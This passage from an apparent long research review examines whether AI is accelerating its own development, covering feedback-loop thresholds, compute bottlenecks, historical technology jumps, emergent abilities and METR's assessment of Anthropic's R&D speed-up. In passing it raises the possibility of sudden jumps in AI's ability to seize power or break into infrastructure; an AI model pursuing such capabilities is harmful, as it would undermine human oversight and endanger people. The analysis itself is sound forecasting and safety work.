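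They estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point.

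Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold of 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold rise is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold rise would mean only about 4 per cent per point. But the recent effect could be above the average. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

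The 15 per cent could be too high or too low. Another estimate, which covers every stage of development, puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the required effect falls to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher required effect.

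Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper came out in September 2026, before METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The 9 per cent figure is weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and hardly any evidence about how long it would stay there.

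### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities may fall as AI improves, because research needs several inputs and the scarcest one can limit overall progress. Human labour could be that input. Suppose AI can write code and run experiments, but only people can judge which questions are worth asking, and that judgement makes up a tenth of the work. If AI does the other nine-tenths a thousand times faster, research as a whole speeds up just under tenfold, and another thousandfold gain would add almost nothing.

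The returns to spending more on AI labour may also diminish quickly. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, but the returns to spending on people fell much more slowly.

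Data could be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers can probably gain from filtering their existing text only once, though AI might help them produce new training tasks indefinitely. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If they are right, data is unlikely to stop the loop.

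Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An AI working with a fixed stock of chips might therefore invent methods it could not use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year, and that an AI without that prospect could search for methods that suit small runs.

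Some research steps have to happen in sequence, even with unlimited chips and researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another. Standard models leave out this constraint, so in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

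Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, and lets new technology raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. But they also tend to share the same biases, so extra copies may add few new ideas. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

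### Two opposite estimates for computing power

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on, it might gain a great deal or almost nothing.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important. If the elasticity is 2, a hundredfold increase in researchers raises research effort about thirtyfold, because they can design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. If it is 0.5, the same increase almost doubles research effort, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it.

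Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. This implies that researchers can replace computing power quite easily.

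Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Testing an idea for a very large model may require an experiment nearly as large as the model. If so, the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that the cost of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The new estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

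These two results have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above one, better software alone could cause an explosion, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, such an explosion requires the direct effect of A on research to exceed one by itself. But if that effect did exceed one, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

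The data are too poor to choose between the estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimated figure, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would not bias the results, but a ratio that changed over time would. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such changes, because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first rests on better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if its model were right.

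An experiment inside an AI company would be much more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

### Explosions through software alone

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software while the stock of chips stays the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson analysed what could happen once AI had automated all AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find better algorithms. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If that number is more than one, each doubling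 of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling. Estimates from past software progress fell on both sides of one, and Eth and Davidson thought an explosion was plausible.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their typical explosion is therefore very fast by ordinary standards, but much smaller than the singularity in the equations.

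Both papers assume that enough weaker researchers can substitute for a better one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. If AI does more work per chip but cannot do more tasks, people become the bottleneck on the remaining ones. If it can do more tasks but does no more work per chip, the company has to spread the same chips across more work. Both kinds of progress must be fast enough, because extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

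To estimate how quickly AI takes on new tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return on taking on new tasks is 3.45, far above the required value of one, though the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower the figure.

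This result answers a different question from the comparison of 9 and 15 per cent, though it may look more favourable to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for the loop to sustain itself. Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, which could be true even if AI doesn't help enough yet.

All these calculations leave out the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this loop to the technological one. In a simple simulation, a singularity follows within six years when AI automates all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The economic loop can therefore compensate for a software loop that is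 too weak by itself. It is probably slower, since companies have to build factories and data centres, which neighbours or governments can block.

### The threshold depends on the loop

The elasticity condition describes a different threshold from the one in the threshold picture. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a very similar condition. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, as the boost that better AI gives to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives testing and reaches the next model counts. The number could therefore be above one at a company with many human researchers that uses AI's contributions efficiently, and below one at a company with highly autonomous AI if most of the AI's work fails review. No particular level of capability,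 including AGI, guarantees a number above one.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the comparison is useful.

| Feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold | 21 | 53 |
| Slightly above it for a time, then below it before AGI | 13 | 12 |
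| Far above it, with AGI and superintelligence in the same burst | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the loop crosses the threshold but falls back below it well before AGI, because research gets harder faster than AI's help grows. This burst of acceleration still brings AGI forward by eleven years. Only the last row resembles the threshold picture, but even there the acceleration begins before AGI and ends as the remaining ideas run out. A new scientific approach could start another burst.

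Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a burst can end. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only the first. Even if AI cuts the computing power needed for that stage by a factor of a hundred, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency does not quite double. The loop may be strong enough to accelerate by itself while the first stage still uses a lot of computing power. Once that stage uses almost none, further improvements to it hardly matter, and the acceleration stops unless AI learns to improve the second stage too.

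An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. The loop would then be well above the threshold while AI still fell short of people at many cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that improves AI at everything else.

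The loop can span more than one company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's published methods, shared software and departing staff. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. A regulator that examined each laboratory's internal loop separately would miss that the two combined were above the threshold.

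## Have past technologies and AI systems improved in jumps?

A feedback loop is only one possible cause of a surge in capabilities. History provides a rough check on all the causes together, because it shows how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends for any reason. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to book prices.

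The researchers started from inventions that people think of as breakthroughs, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, so these trends are not a random sample. They then looked for records of something each invention should have improved, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They measured each jump as the number of years the rise would have taken at the earlier pace, minus the years it actually took. If a record rises by 200 units in five years, and the earlier pace was 2 units a year, the jump is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

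They found 63 events that produced a jump of at least ten years' progress. Only ten of these produced a jump of more than a century's progress where the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump obvious.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 |
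| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
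| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained one of these large jumps. AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. The average chance of a large jump in a given trend was about 0.1 per cent a year, but the jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that jumps were more common than she had expected.

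Two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped by ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a data point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. These results offer limited reassurance, because a fast-moving field can make enormous progress in ten years. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about a billion, so AI could improve enough in one step to transform the world and still fall far short of the study's ten-year bar.

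### What the large jumps had in common

Most of the jumps were in a single feature of a product rather than in how well it did its job. AI Impacts found a jump of at least a century's progress in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a product's features, such as the size of ships. It found none in the six trends that tracked how well a product served its main purpose. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

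Six trends are too few to prove much, but they are some evidence against a jump in AI's overall usefulness. They are not evidence against a jump in its ability to seize power, because nobody is trying to sell that ability.

Several jumps happened because steady progress on one measure suddenly began to affect another. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, which is hardly a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained both speed and range over the next 16 years, and the extra speed didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles. That aeroplane crossed about four times faster than the best liner.

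The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to go far it must already be moving very fast when its engines cut out. Any such missile that can cross the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, whereas the fastest aeroplane in the record had managed 288. Rockets could therefore improve gradually and still produce a huge jump in crossing speed when they first had the range.

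Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's count, the rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Some jumps were not followed by faster progress. After the tallest pyramid was built, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

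### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the best-known argument about jumps in AI. Researchers already knew that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it for longer. The paper pointed out that many particular skills did not improve smoothly. Small and medium-sized models did no better than chance, and then a large model could suddenly do the task. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models.

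They listed 137 examples. Three-digit addition is typical. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got 1 per cent of sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. GPT-3 also failed, at every size, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about three times as many parameters. If useful skills could appear suddenly as models grew, dangerous skills might too.

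In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L.

For a task with 50 steps, this gives:

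| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent lifts success on the whole task from about 0.5 to about 60 per cent. Researchers who count only perfect answers will therefore see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though counting mistakes would show steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and so will often look completely unable to do the task.

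Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they set many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that, of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

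Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains. On six of their tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, since some jumps also appeared on tasks that required only one choice.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that counting wrong digits is a strange way to score arithmetic. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Their survey also covers several later experiments that found jumps without all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes, measured each one's confidence in the right answer, and still saw sudden gains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)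 reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length.

As Berti and colleagues recount, Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that whether a model gains an ability depends partly on luck. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, starting each from different random numbers. Near the size at which an ability usually appears, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had failed. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A company that trains one very large model at a time could therefore see an ability appear suddenly, even if the average across many such models would rise gradually.

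Results across many models fit this account. In 2025, Sun and Wang studied 5,755 models on twelve widely used tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. A single model can still acquire a particular skill abruptly, though the marking scheme often makes the change look more abrupt than it is. None of these experiments found a model size at which most skills appear together, which is what a surge at AGI would look like.

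A jump that results only from how a task is scored can still matter in practice, because someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly has no use for a model that makes five mistakes.

### A bend in the trend, and one possible jump

METR's time horizons are the most widely used record of recent progress. In March 2025, METR estimated that these horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. But *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the revision, put the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

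The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and would soon be unable to expand it so fast. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when they double every seven months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

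This is a large change of pace, but not a jump, because no single model accounts for it. The speed-up may also be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had little early data to compare with. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons on those problems doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, rising from 24 minutes to 38 hours.

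Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a real jump. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and placed it on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only 1 point above the trend, within the normal error. That score is little evidence of whether Anthropic's best model would stay ahead of the old trend, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

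Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals, since outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's own index. Second, Anthropic could have used unusually large amounts of computing power, which would bring progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Third, the model could have picked up general skills for managing long tasks. Fourth, AI could already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought a fluke or a big training run most plausible, but could not rule out the others.

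Later models provide better evidence than any analysis of a single point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide plausible range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubled in October 2025, a model released six months later should be about 6.8 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is close to that prediction. It now looks more like an early point on a faster trend than a jump followed by a return to the old pace, whatever share of the speed-up comes from AI itself.

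### Leading mathematicians, and miscounting mugs

Mathematics has changed faster than any of these indexes suggest. In 2020 the best language model got a fifth of three-digit additions wrong. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

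The number of famous open problems that AI has helped to settle went from zero to several in little more than a year. AI Impacts' study would not count this as a jump, because it excludes measures that start at zero. On such measures, the first example of any invention is infinitely far ahead of the trend. Mathematicians would still be right to see the change as sudden.

Long tasks help to explain how gradual improvement could feel like a jump. One wrong step ruins a proof, so the success rate on long proofs stays near zero until each step is very reliable. But a proof checker lets researchers discard the failures, so a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt is usually enough if they can make a thousand independent attempts. AI can therefore become useful for mathematics while it is still far too unreliable for work that nobody can check, such as giving medical advice without a doctor.

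*Humanity's First Exam* tests the other end of the range, with 544 questions that are easy for people. To answer one, a model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To answer another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on them.

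The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Much of that drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with it than with text. The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions on which a failure would be surprising. But it does show that models that can do research mathematics still fail in this way.

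Time horizons show the same unevenness within software. By Todd's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 50 per cent of 14-hour tasks, but it reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about one hour. If its mistakes were spread evenly over working time, it would reach 80 per cent on tasks of about four and a half hours. It must therefore fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

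Models also struggle with tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

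A system like this has no obvious general level of ability. It is above nearly everyone at proving theorems, about equal to an expert at many programming tasks, and below an ordinary adult at some questions about pictures. This unevenness also makes it less likely that people will lose their advantage in every field at once. They have already lost it in some fields and may keep it in others for years.

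### What a smooth curve can hide

An average can change smoothly even when some of its components jump. If an index is the plain average of 37 tests, and a model suddenly goes from 0 to 100 per cent on one of them, the index rises by less than 3 points. That test could measure whether a model can break into a power station. Loss works the same way, since it fell steadily through the range of model sizes in which GPT-3 learned to add.

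Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) contrasts AI scores with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat, but nobody can show that each extra point on a test is the same amount of extra ability. For some goals, such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first few per cent of successes are enough to change the world, while for others, such as driving, a 95 per cent success rate is close to worthless. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models, but doubts that we can use them to tell whether progress is speeding up.

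Lewis is right that no single curve can settle this. The case for a recent speed-up is somewhat stronger than he allows, because it rests on several measures with different scales. But these measures could all mislead in the same direction, since many of them involve programming.

The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had grown at an accelerating rate in the decades before it, and it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. If AI progress is accelerating too, a model that looks like a jump above a straight line may fit a steeper curve.

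Smooth curves are still useful for prediction when someone knows what level matters. Grace thinks that anyone who had plotted the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump of 1957, because the speed needed to cross an ocean follows from physics. Partial scores might give a similar warning in AI, since they rise before a model can complete the whole task. But Wei and colleagues found that they could not use these early gains to predict how large a model would have to be to succeed. For most dangerous abilities, nobody yet knows what level matters.

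## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In May 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day that spring as in 2024. An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research, and Anthropic accepts that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

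Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold increase in code might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only the coding. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of the work, but it falls if the new code is worth less. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is padded to a similar degree, the gain at Anthropic falls to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

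Anthropic's staff give higher figures, such as the fourfold gain they reported in the spring, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer. In a February 2026 update, METR found that developers who returned for a later study took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both results are also consistent with no effect. Both estimates may be too low, because the people and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the trial's results.

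Claude also helps much more with some parts of research than with others. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This rise shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than researchers' judgement, because the sample contains only moments when the person chose badly.

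### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment tried to measure the overall pace of AI research at Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each type of training, staff numbers, data on how employees used AI, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

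METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

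The internal scores of unreleased models don't fit a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by progress at Anthropic's old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue for that pattern from the public models alone. The internal scores may still fit a mixture of a step up and a faster pace. A commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

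METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

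Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

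Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and its private estimates were already close to them. In a public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Whether the figure is above or below two matters because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that policy's early-warning threshold in July.

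### A rival explanation

AI may not be the main cause of the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That speed-up was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic has also sped up once, by about the same amount, in late 2025, and may simply have expanded the same kind of training a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough.

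This could also explain why the acceleration in METR's assessment fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. But if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, the earlier industry-wide trend would include much of that faster pace, and any later acceleration would look smaller.

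OpenAI kept up its faster pace without much help from AI, so Anthropic's faster pace could last too, whatever caused it. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic put into each type of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be partly right, if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI has since become its main cause. The public data don't settle how much each contributed, so anyone who accepts the 80 per cent figure is trusting METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

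### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of perhaps ten. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capabilities depend on both training computing power and algorithms. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so in Cotra's calculation better algorithms have to account for the whole increase in the pace of progress. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is 3 times as fast if they supplied half of progress, and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large the acceleration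 is and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers looking for better algorithms need chips to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter equally, with research output equal to the square root of their product. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to produce 2 to 3 times the output.

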